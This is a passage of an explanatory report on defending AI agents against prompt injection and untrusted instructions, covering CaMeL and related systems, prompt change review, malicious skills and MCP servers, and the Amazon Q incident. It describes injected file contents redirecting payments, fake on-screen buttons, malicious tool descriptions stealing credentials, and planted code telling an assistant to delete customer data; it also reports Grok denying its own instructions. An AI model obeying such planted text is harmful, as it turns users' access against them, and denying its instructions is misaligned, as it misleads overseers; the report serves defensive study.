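Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of usefulness in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest, but two later sets of reruns gave less favourable results. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. The banking figures below are for GPT-5.2, and some of the attack runs on CaMeL didn't finish.

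| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, adapted (full benchmark) | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL without policies (banking) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies (banking) | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori (banking) | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

The adapted run may understate CaMeL's abilities because it needed new code to connect the system to the benchmark. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. The banking samples are small, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more, but a second model also completed 18 of 48 tasks with the policies on.

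Most of the loss in the banking tests came from the policies. Planning before reading any data provided much of the security by itself. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required a tool call or file access that would not normally appear in the plan. A developer who can't write good policies would therefore still benefit a lot from CaMeL's planning step. But when a task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the model sometimes wrote a plan flexible enough to carry out almost any instruction.

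CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. Many companies would probably rather pay nearly three times as much than use an assistant that fails most of its tasks.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide, for each tool, which data may go where. The policy blocks legitimate work if it is too strict and lets attacks through if it is too loose, and for some requests no policy avoids both problems. Garby and colleagues cite an observation from the work on TypeGuard, a similar system, that many benchmark tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit". TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same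 conditions.

Randori deals with this by letting a plan declare that it will trust a particular piece of data, which the paper calls endorsement. The model must do this while writing the plan, before it sees any outside text. With one model, endorsement raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Both successful attacks on Randori were on a task that asked the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed them. Without endorsement, Randori would have blocked these attacks, but it also couldn't have done the task with the original file.

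CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as "no rejection email before a recruiter has approved the list", because it checks each tool call as it happens. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a map of its possible steps and searches for a path that breaks such a rule. It searches before running any tools, so a long job doesn't fail at the last step, and it gives the offending path to the model to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also use a model to translate rules from English into formal logic. This saves work, but someone should check the translation, since the software will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

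Policies are hardest to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An email tool has a clear purpose, but a click might delete a file or accept cookies, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents without policies. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans have to anticipate what might appear. They averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo.

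The adapted system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, which is better than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen. However, an attacker could still use a fake button to steer the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan.

Developers can now get data labels in a standard product. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES, a system in its Agent Framework that labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels carry over automatically through tool calls. Foerster and colleagues explain that, unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one action at a time and hides tool results from the planner. It also makes some deliberate compromises, such as not tracking secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch, as Garby and colleagues note.

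### Human approval

When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, the usual fallback is to ask the user. This works only if the user reads the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about mental fatigue and cite research suggesting that people who find such requests annoying may stop reading them. They also note that many of the commands that agents propose mean nothing to people who aren't computer experts. OWASP reports that many developers run coding agents with automatic approval, which gives the agents the developers' full permissions with very little oversight.

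Approval can also come too late. OpenAI points out that once an agent has read sensitive records, they might leak through another permitted route even if each outgoing message needs approval. Approval therefore works best alongside limits on what the agent can read.

Asking for approval less often should help people review more carefully. A recruiter who has to approve each of 200 file openings will soon click without looking. The same recruiter might properly check a single list of twelve people the assistant proposes to reject, with a link to each CV. Reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer, according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, though much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss data encoded in invisible characters.

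Data labels can further reduce the number of requests. Microsoft has built prototypes that track information with labels for its Copilot command-line agent and for MCP, and says its earlier research showed that such tracking reduces the need for human intervention. The recruiting assistant could automatically send a message that contained only the candidate's own details, and ask the recruiter only when a message included something from another applicant's file.

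Some developers want models to handle some approvals. Codex already has a model that reviews approval requests, and Meta plans research on "oversight agents" for background tasks where interrupting a person would be disruptive or ineffective. A model isn't subject to the fatigue a person might feel after 200 requests, but if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, an injection might mislead both.

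## How should changes to an agent's instructions be reviewed and recorded?

Limits on tools and data contain the damage from untrusted text, but they help less when an employee edits the system prompt, because the edit carries the developer's authority and affects every conversation once it goes live. In ordinary software, code review and version history guard against the same risk. In 2025, xAI twice had to explain edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, that had gone live without review.

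### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's publicly visible system prompt that told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which Musk runs, said an employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should.

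Openness about Grok's instructions got the line removed, but by then Grok had already been withholding sources from its users. A colleague who read the line before it went live would probably have stopped it, since the wording made its purpose plain.

The second edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, affected the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. When CNBC asked Grok whether it was programmed to promote the claim, it said it wasn't, so asking a model about its instructions can't replace keeping a record of changes to them.

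Unlike in February, there was a review process for the employee to get round. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and that the person who made the edit circumvented it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises that xAI made in response:

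- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for hosting code, so that the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks that would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review;
- to set up a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The second promise matters most. A rule requiring review of each change would have been enough to stop the well-meaning employee in February. By May xAI already had that rule, so it needed software to block unreviewed prompts from being deployed.

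### Prompts in version control

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, recommends a workflow with two stages. In the first, the team is still finding out what works, and it treats each variation of a prompt as an experiment. It records the wording along with the exact model version, settings such as temperature, and the test results. An entry for the recruiting assistant might look like this:

```
prompt:       score-cv, version 14
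change:       ask for evidence of each skill
model:        exact name and version
temperature:  0
result:       43 of 50 test CVs scored within
              10 points of the recruiter's score
```

If version 14 of the instructions did better than version 13, the team could check the log to see whether it had also switched models in between. Without a record of the switch, the team might credit the new wording with an improvement that came from the model.

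The second stage begins once the prompt has done well in extensive testing. The team moves it into a file in the application's Git repository and then changes it through the same process as code. A developer records each edit as a commit with a short message and opens a pull request, where colleagues can comment on it. The edit goes live only after peer review, automated tests and approval. AWS calls this "prompts as code". AWS also allows developers to write prompts directly into the program, though a separate file makes an edit easier to notice among other changes.

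AWS warns that this workflow often creates a bottleneck because it excludes people who don't program. For the recruiting assistant, the person who best knows what counts as relevant experience is probably a recruiter, who may never have used Git. AWS considers the ideal to be a dedicated prompt registry, where people edit prompts through an ordinary web interface. As the advanced strategy, it suggests a hybrid in which staff work in the registry and Git remains the auditable source of truth.

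Security depends a lot on how a team connects the registry to Git. If the registry turns a recruiter's edit into a pull request, the edit gets the same review as any other. If the registry sends the edit straight to the live assistant and copies it to Git afterwards, the team has a good history but no review, and an edit like the one in February 2025 could happen again.

### What the ETSI standard requires

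AWS's guidance is advice to its customers, while *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted it that December as a European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

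| What developers do | Strength |
|---|---|
| Keep an audit trail that covers the lifecycle of models, datasets and prompts | Shall |
| Have tools to track, authenticate and version their assets | Shall |
| Address security risks that arise from a new or updated setting | Shall |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration | Should |
| Repeat security testing after a major update | Should |

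The first and fourth rows overlap oddly. The standard requires developers to keep an audit trail for prompts but only recommends logging each change to the system prompt. A company could perhaps satisfy the requirement by recording which prompt each release used, without recording who edited it between releases. The standard also doesn't require a second person to approve a prompt change, so a company could meet every requirement on prompts and still let one employee rewrite its assistant's instructions alone.

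The guide to the original specification (ETSI, 2025) goes further and works through several imaginary products, including a chatbot. The chatbot's log records the date of each prompt change, the ID of the person who made it and a description. Administrators get an alert when someone modifies an important template that contains guardrails, and the company keeps backups of its prompts so it can restore an earlier version. Only data scientists can change the system prompt and templates, and only through the automated pipeline that tests and releases software.

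This last measure is the most relevant to the edit of May 2025. If the live system accepts prompts only from the pipeline, an employee can't skip the review by editing the live prompt. Someone who controls the pipeline could still skip it, which is a good reason to have the alerts as well. However, restricting changes to data scientists makes AWS's problem worse. A company could avoid this by letting recruiters propose edits and restricting only who can release them.

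### Rules files

Rules files are usually in version control with the code, but reviewers may not look at them closely. OWASP advises teams to review changes to these files and to custom system prompt files with the same scrutiny as changes to the build pipeline.

As with a build pipeline's configuration file, one bad line in an agent's rules file can take effect automatically and with a lot of privilege. The pipeline's file tells a server which commands to run whenever the code changes, often with access to passwords and deployment keys. The rules file takes effect whenever a developer starts an agent in the project, and the agent may have that developer's full permissions.

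OWASP suggests several ways to make sure someone reads each change. Teams can set up an automated check that flags any pull request that touches a known rules file, and they can use a CODEOWNERS file to assign reviewers to sensitive files. Outside contributors should not be able to add or change rules files without a security review, and an agent should not be able to change its own rules files without a developer's explicit approval. OWASP also recommends auditing a project's existing rules files for instructions that weaken security, such as telling an agent to ignore certain kinds of file.

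Automated flags are useful because reviewers tend to look for the change they were told about. If a developer asks an agent to fix a date format, the agent may also update dependencies, reformat unrelated tests or edit a configuration file. According to OWASP, failing to notice such extra edits is the most common review failure in agentic coding. A reviewer could easily miss a new line in AGENTS.md in the same pull request.

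Pull request reviews cover only files in the shared project, so a team may never see a user's personal CLAUDE.md or the notes that Claude Code keeps. Two developers can therefore run the same agent on the same project with different instructions, and the team would consider both sets approved.

### What a reviewer can see in a diff

A reviewer normally looks at a diff, which shows the lines that a change removes and adds. A diff of a prompt makes it easy to spot a password, an order to ignore certain sources or the deletion of a safety rule. It also shows new placeholders, which probably get less attention than they should. Even when an edit looks minor, such as replacing a fixed job title with `{job_title}`, the reviewer has to find out who supplies the value. If applicants do, the edit has opened a new route for prompt injection.

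Predicting what the model will do with the new wording is much harder. Here is a small change to the recruiting assistant's instructions:

```
- Score only the experience that the CV describes.
+ Score the experience that the CV describes.
```

The developer may have removed "only" because the sentence sounded stiff. The model might still score candidates as before, or it might start weighing a candidate's university or home town in every application. The diff can't show which will happen, because any sentence in a prompt can influence any part of the answer. Paixão and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewording or reformatting a prompt changed a model's accuracy, and changing a tool's description affected how often a model used the tool.

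A diff can also hide a contradiction, since it usually shows only a few unchanged lines around the edit. Tafreshipour and colleagues studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source Python projects, up to August 2024. In one, a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end of the prompt. In another, a developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left the action's label as "BUY". Each edit looks sensible by itself, so a reviewer would need to read the whole prompt to see the problem.

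They confirmed 15 contradictions of this kind, or about one in every 84 changes. A language model had picked out 205 suspicious changes for them to check, so it may have missed other contradictions. Still, outright contradictions seem uncommon, and a reviewer who reads the whole prompt should find most of them.

Reading is less helpful for catching edits that don't work. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to compare the model's responses before and after documented prompt changes, but only 7 of 101 projects had suitable tests or sample inputs. The responses changed as the developers had intended in four projects and did not change in two, even though one of those two edits had added worked examples. In the seventh, the model introduced content beyond what the edit specified. Seven projects are too few to show how often edits fail, but most of these developers had little besides their own reading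 to judge their edits by, because they lacked suitable tests.

### From source files to the assembled request

A reviewer who reads the whole prompt file may still not see what the model receives. Paixão and colleagues avoided this problem by running each release once and capturing the request it sent. Each run used a fresh, isolated environment with an empty working folder and the same short user message. Of the 1,911 stable releases published before 25 August 2026, 25 failed to send a request. Before comparing one release with the next, they masked values that change by themselves, such as the date and the version number.

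The captured requests show how much a reviewer would miss by reading only the system prompt.

| Agent | Tool definitions as a share of the latest request | Change in request size, first to latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 2.3 times as large |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% | 4.5 times as large |
| OpenCode | 63.2% | Almost a quarter smaller |
| Codex | 40.5% | 7.8 times as large |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% | 1.4 times as large |

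The system prompt makes up only 13% of the latest Claude Code request. The description of one tool for coordinating several agents is longer than all of the request's instruction text. That description includes a rule that the model may use the tool only when the user has explicitly asked for that kind of work. A reviewer would have to read the tool descriptions to find this limit on Claude Code's behaviour.

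The requests also change in bursts. Only 29% of releases changed any instruction or tool from the previous release, and 5 to 10 releases accounted for half of all the editing in each agent. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Anyone who compared only the releases before and after this change would have seen almost no difference.

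Source files can mislead a reviewer in other ways. A developer can give the model new instructions without editing any prompt file, by changing one line of code so that the program sends a different file. The text may also come from a component that somebody else maintains, or depend on a default setting or a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off. Paixão and colleagues found these cases common enough that they couldn't rely on the usual method of tracing changed lines back to the last commit that edited them. Instead, they had an AI agent explore the code and identify the commits responsible. Human reviewers checked 798 of the agent's links to commits and judged 795 correct.

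They recommend documenting the captured instructions alongside each release. A team could use the same technique before a release by having its program assemble the old and new requests and showing reviewers the difference. This would immediately reveal a swapped prompt file, but not anything that reaches the model later, such as a skill's instructions or the description of a tool that a user connects. The study has the same limitation because it covers only the first request of each session, made in an empty folder with no rules files.

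### Whether developers record their reasons

A diff shows what changed, but reviewers and future maintainers also need to know why. Paixão and colleagues looked for reasons in the public history of the four open-source agents, which do not include Claude Code. They grouped the commits behind the changes into 496 units, most of them pull requests. To find the reason for each, a language model read the commit messages, any pull request and its reviews, and any linked issues. People checked a sample of the model's answers.

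| Reason recorded | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the change to the instructions or tools | 236 | 48% |
| Only for the code change that came with it | 208 | 42% |
| None | 52 | 10% |

Developers mostly explained changes to the instructions when they were trying to correct the model's behaviour. For example, one Gemini CLI pull request fixed an agent that could make changes when the user had only asked a question. When the instructions changed as part of a new feature, developers usually explained only the feature.

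Reviewed changes seem to be better documented. Of the 56 commits made outside a pull request, 38% gave no reason for the change, compared with 7% of the 440 pull requests. This may be partly because developers skip the pull request for edits they consider trivial. But a pull request also has a space for a description and lets colleagues ask questions, so it probably makes some difference.

The older study, by Tafreshipour and colleagues, found much sparser records. Of 931 commits that changed a prompt, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the change in their messages. Most of those messages were no more informative than "Update prompts", and only 62, or about 7% of all the commits, gave any specifics.

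The 21.9% and 48% figures measure different things, so the rise doesn't show that developers have got better at this. The earlier figure covers commit messages that mention the prompt at all, while the later one covers stated reasons, including those in reviews and issues. The earlier study also looked at hundreds of open-source projects of all kinds, whereas three of the four agents in the later one come from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which have the resources for more thorough review. If these teams leave out the reason about half the time, smaller ones probably do no better.

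Only 13 of the 496 units cited safety or security as a reason, but more may have affected security. Paixão and colleagues also counted units that modified text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, and of the 24 that gave a reason, 13 cited the model's behaviour and two cited safety. A developer who tells an agent to ask before deleting files may well think of the change as correcting annoying behaviour. Someone who later searches the history for security changes will then find hardly any of the relevant edits.

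Deleting an instruction is also risky when nobody has recorded the reason for it. Suppose the recruiting assistant's prompt includes the sentence "Never quote the CV in your explanation." It might protect applicants' privacy, block a known route for prompt injection, or work around a tendency of a model the company stopped using last year. A maintainer who can't tell which will probably leave it in, and the prompt will keep growing. Paixão and colleagues suggest linking each revision to the behaviour it is meant to produce, the models it applies to and the tests that check it.

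### Published prompts and the prompts in use

xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts extended review to the public, but this works only if the published text is the text in use. It wasn't always. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed instructions in its system prompt, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, which Willison called inadequate. He suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

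Two months after promising to let the public comment on every change, xAI made a harmful change that the public couldn't see. The company may have left the text unpublished by mistake, but the effect on outsiders was the same as if it had hidden the text.

The later record is less clear. The same month, xAI said it had adjusted Grok 4's prompts to fix two other problems and had shared the details on GitHub. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. Yet in late October, xAI's GitHub page had shown no update to them since 2 September. Around May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, showed about six months without a new commit. The prompts were still public that September.

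When no updates appear on GitHub, outsiders can't tell from GitHub alone whether the prompts stayed the same or xAI changed them without publishing the new versions. The published files are also templates, so even an up-to-date copy leaves out whatever the program fills in at run time.

Anthropic has posted the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the published versions omit the descriptions of the tools available to the model, and the updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through the API. The record is still useful for comparing versions. Willison had Claude Code turn Anthropic's page into a Git history so that he could read the differences between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as a diff. The institute found no comparable openness about the prompts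 of frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

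## How should instructions written by others be handled?

A team can review every edit to its own prompts and still run instructions that nobody on the team wrote. The recruiting assistant's developer might download a skill for assessing engineers, connect a calendar service through MCP and copy a prompt template that another company shared. Each is like a software dependency, a component a program takes from someone else.

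### Someone else's text, the user's access

Programmers are careful about dependencies because a component usually runs with all the access of the program that includes it. Skills are similar. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, installing a skill typically gives it the user's full privileges on the computer, with little scrutiny. For the recruiting assistant, those privileges could include access to every applicant's file.

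Unlike a code library, which does nothing until a program installs or runs it, a tool's description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, because the description goes to the model along with the rest of the request. A shared prompt takes effect as soon as someone pastes it in, and the copy usually keeps no link to its source, so the team may have no record that it depends on anyone else.

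Ordinary malware scanners check code, which may be the wrong place to look. Liu and colleagues identified 632 flaws in 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, the plain-language file, and only 8.5% in scripts. Only 209 of the 632 flaws fell into the study's instruction-level categories, which cover attempts to manipulate the model, so at least 323 of the 532 in SKILL.md were something else, such as directions to download and run a script. A conventional scanner could catch many of those if it scanned the documentation as well as the code.

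*MalSkillBench* (2026) also examined 703 malicious skills from public collections and found that 86.3% used a familiar method, in which a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Attacks written in plain text can work without this installation step.

### Approved lists and pinned versions

OWASP advises teams to audit the MCP servers they use (the programs that provide tools to agents), keep a list of approved servers and tools, and require approval before agents connect to new ones. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends reviewing tool definitions the way teams review source code.

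An approval is only good for the text that somebody read. Teams therefore pin a dependency, which means specifying the exact version they approved. They can also store its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. For tool definitions, OWASP recommends saving a snapshot and comparing it with what the server sends later. A comparison for the recruiting assistant's calendar tool might show:

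```
  tool:         book_interview
  description:  Book an interview slot for a candidate.
+               Include the candidate's phone number.
```

The provider may only want to send text-message reminders, but the new line would also give applicants' personal data to another company. Without the comparison, the agent could start sharing the data before anyone had agreed to it.

Changes like this may be common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had made what the study calls a silent change, keeping the same identifiers but changing their description or destination. This figure overstates the problem, because even a corrected typo in the description would count. A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host.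 Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show users whether one has changed. Kraishan recommends recording them and requiring the user's consent again when the host changes. In the meantime, the user's software can store the host and the package's hash from the first connection and warn the user if either changes.

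Pinning can keep a bad version in place, and it delays security fixes until someone approves the update. It also does not stop a remote provider from changing what a tool does without changing its description. If a pinned skill tells the agent to download and run a script, the agent will run whatever the script's host is serving at the time. Liu and colleagues note that remote scripts let attackers change a skill's behavior after installation.

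### Sources, signatures and isolation

A digital signature lets software check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest or careful, so a team still has to decide which publishers to trust.

A familiar name is a weaker reason to trust instructions than a signature. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces, one with 2,032 downloads, that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have taken over the repositories' names and supplied new contents. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and advised the marketplaces to distribute the skills themselves instead of linking to GitHub. Popularity is also weak evidence, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars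 and the number of weaknesses in its code.

An agent's tool descriptions all share one request, so even if every tool is approved, text from a calendar provider could influence how the model uses the email tool. Ordinary programs mostly avoid this problem. OWASP also warns about a malicious server that registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate one to intercept its calls. Isolating providers from each other reduces both risks. For example, a separate agent with no email tool could handle the calendar and return only its answer, which the main agent should still treat as untrusted.

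Users can't count on their software to catch malicious descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven programs that connect to MCP servers and found that such descriptions could lead to stolen credentials and that protection varied among the programs.

### What surveys of MCP servers found

Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers and scanned it for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. The scanner flagged 11.1% of the servers for at least one high-severity weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them real. Correcting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a high-severity weakness to about 7.6%.

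| High-severity weakness | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Network access open to anyone | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Passing a user's credential on to another service | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Letting input run as a command | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | – |

The last row is surprising, given how much researchers have written about malicious tool descriptions. The scanner could detect only fairly obvious wording, so it may have missed disguised instructions. Still, the result suggests careless network settings are much more common in the official registry than openly hostile descriptions. One person did all the checking, and a second reviewer might have classified some cases differently.

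In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead of reading their code. Padilla found 68 reportable vulnerabilities among 414 servers reachable from the internet in July 2026. Of those servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, although some may have used another method.

### How many public skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are vulnerable or malicious range from well under 1% to almost half, mainly because the studies counted different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities of any kind, intentional or not. Holzbauer and colleagues collected the marketplaces' own scan results. Liu and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed as malicious, as did *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026).

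| Source of the figure | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Pattern search and a language model | 26.1% vulnerable |
| Marketplace scanners, reported by Holzbauer and colleagues | Three marketplaces, early 2026 | Automated scans | 6%, 23% and 46.8% flagged |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Automated search, test runs and two reviewers | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
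| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 skills, April 2026 | Program analysis, test runs and manual review | 627 malicious (0.95%) |

Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for attempts to steal them or contact undocumented addresses. The behavior of 762 of the skills warranted a closer look, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and security testers.

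The 0.16% is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most a minute, and reviewers who examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. At that rate, the tests would have missed about 80 attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the tests had not activated, so the true number could be much higher. But even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, they would make up only 4.4% of the collection.

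Holzbauer and colleagues studied false alarms more directly. They took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each with the GitHub project it came from. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but makes sense inside a password manager. Only 15 skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That percentage applies only to flagged skills, and the sample excluded ClawHub, one of the three marketplaces, because its skills had no GitHub project for comparison. An attacker could also get past this check by writing a project description that matches a malicious skill.

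### OpenClaw and its scanners

ClawHub is the public skill collection for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that quickly became popular in early 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 malicious skills that researchers found on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as legitimate tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems, and used convincing documentation to trick people into installing malware.

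Koi Research audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), a count that later rose to 824 (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). *From Instructions to Exploits* found only 0.95% on the same site in April, but the collection had grown enormously by then and the two studies used different methods. A few publishers can also change the percentage a lot. In Liu and colleagues' study of other collections, one attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* also found that a small number of publishers were behind most of its 627 malicious skills. By 15 July, only 23 of those 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

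In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines, would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub computes each skill's hash and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed it. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model summarises what the skill would do, starting with SKILL.md. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on those rated suspicious and blocks those rated malicious. It repeats the scans daily.

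OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature". The language model is meant to help detect them, but the skill's text might mislead it too.

By the end of May, ClawHub was also using a program that searches for risky patterns and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Another language model combined the evidence into a verdict. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the results for 67,453 skills, of which 25,504 were classified as "suspicious" and 206 as "malicious". Signing had been proposed but not yet introduced.

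The three scanners rarely agreed, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of them. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the skills judged malicious and SkillSpector 6.8%, but SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of those judged suspicious. Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners looking for different things, with VirusTotal better suited to known malware and SkillSpector to instructions that give an agent too much access.

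That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often each scanner is right. To find out, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The labelers judged whether each skill raised a concern that a person should review, which is a broader category than malice.

| Scanner | Concerning skills that it flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
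|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had cleared. These figures apply to 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to the scanned versions, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Even so, a clean scan seems a weak reason to give a skill access to applicants' files. Other users' opinions are seldom available either, because 77.9% of ClawHub's listings had no stars and no comments.

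### The Amazon Q release

Hostile instructions can also come from a supplier a team has good reason to trust. In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its Q Developer coding assistant that contained an attacker's code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the product's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the product's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

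In its bulletin, AWS calls the addition "malicious code" but doesn't describe its purpose. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that the code instructed the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent, but a syntax error made the call fail. AWS says this prevented any changes to customers' systems.

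The customers were lucky that the attacker needed working code to deliver the instructions, because a mistyped instruction in a skill or rules file might still have worked.

An approved list would not have blocked the release, because it came from Amazon. A customer who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided it, at least until the next update. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0.

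AWS (2025) explained in a companion bulletin how the attacker had obtained the token. If CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software, automatically built a change proposed by an outsider, the code in that change could extract the token. AWS added protections to CodeBuild and advised customers not to build changes from untrusted contributors automatically.

CodeBuild now also offers an approval check, on by default for new projects. According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, CodeBuild doesn't build a change from an unknown contributor until a trusted contributor has reviewed it and posted a comment naming the exact version to build. This works like pinning, because the approval applies only to that version and not to anything the contributor adds later.

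ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos* links the approval check to a later discovery rather than to the Amazon Q incident. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026), AWS disclosed that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a related weakness in four other AWS repositories. The filters meant to limit who could start a build were too loose. AWS corrected them within 48 hours and audited its other open-source repositories. These measures make it harder for a stranger to get text into a release, but a reviewer still has to notice any destructive instructions for an agent in a proposed change.

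## How can a prompt be tested, and what does passing show?

Reading a prompt doesn't show how often a model will comply with it, so someone has to run it. Developers mostly do this by hand. In their follow-up study of people who change prompts, Liang and colleagues found that most answered their questions about a prompt manually, even where a tool could have helped. A developer who edits the recruiting assistant's prompt and likes its scores on three CVs has learned very little about how it will score the next thousand.

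### The parts of a test

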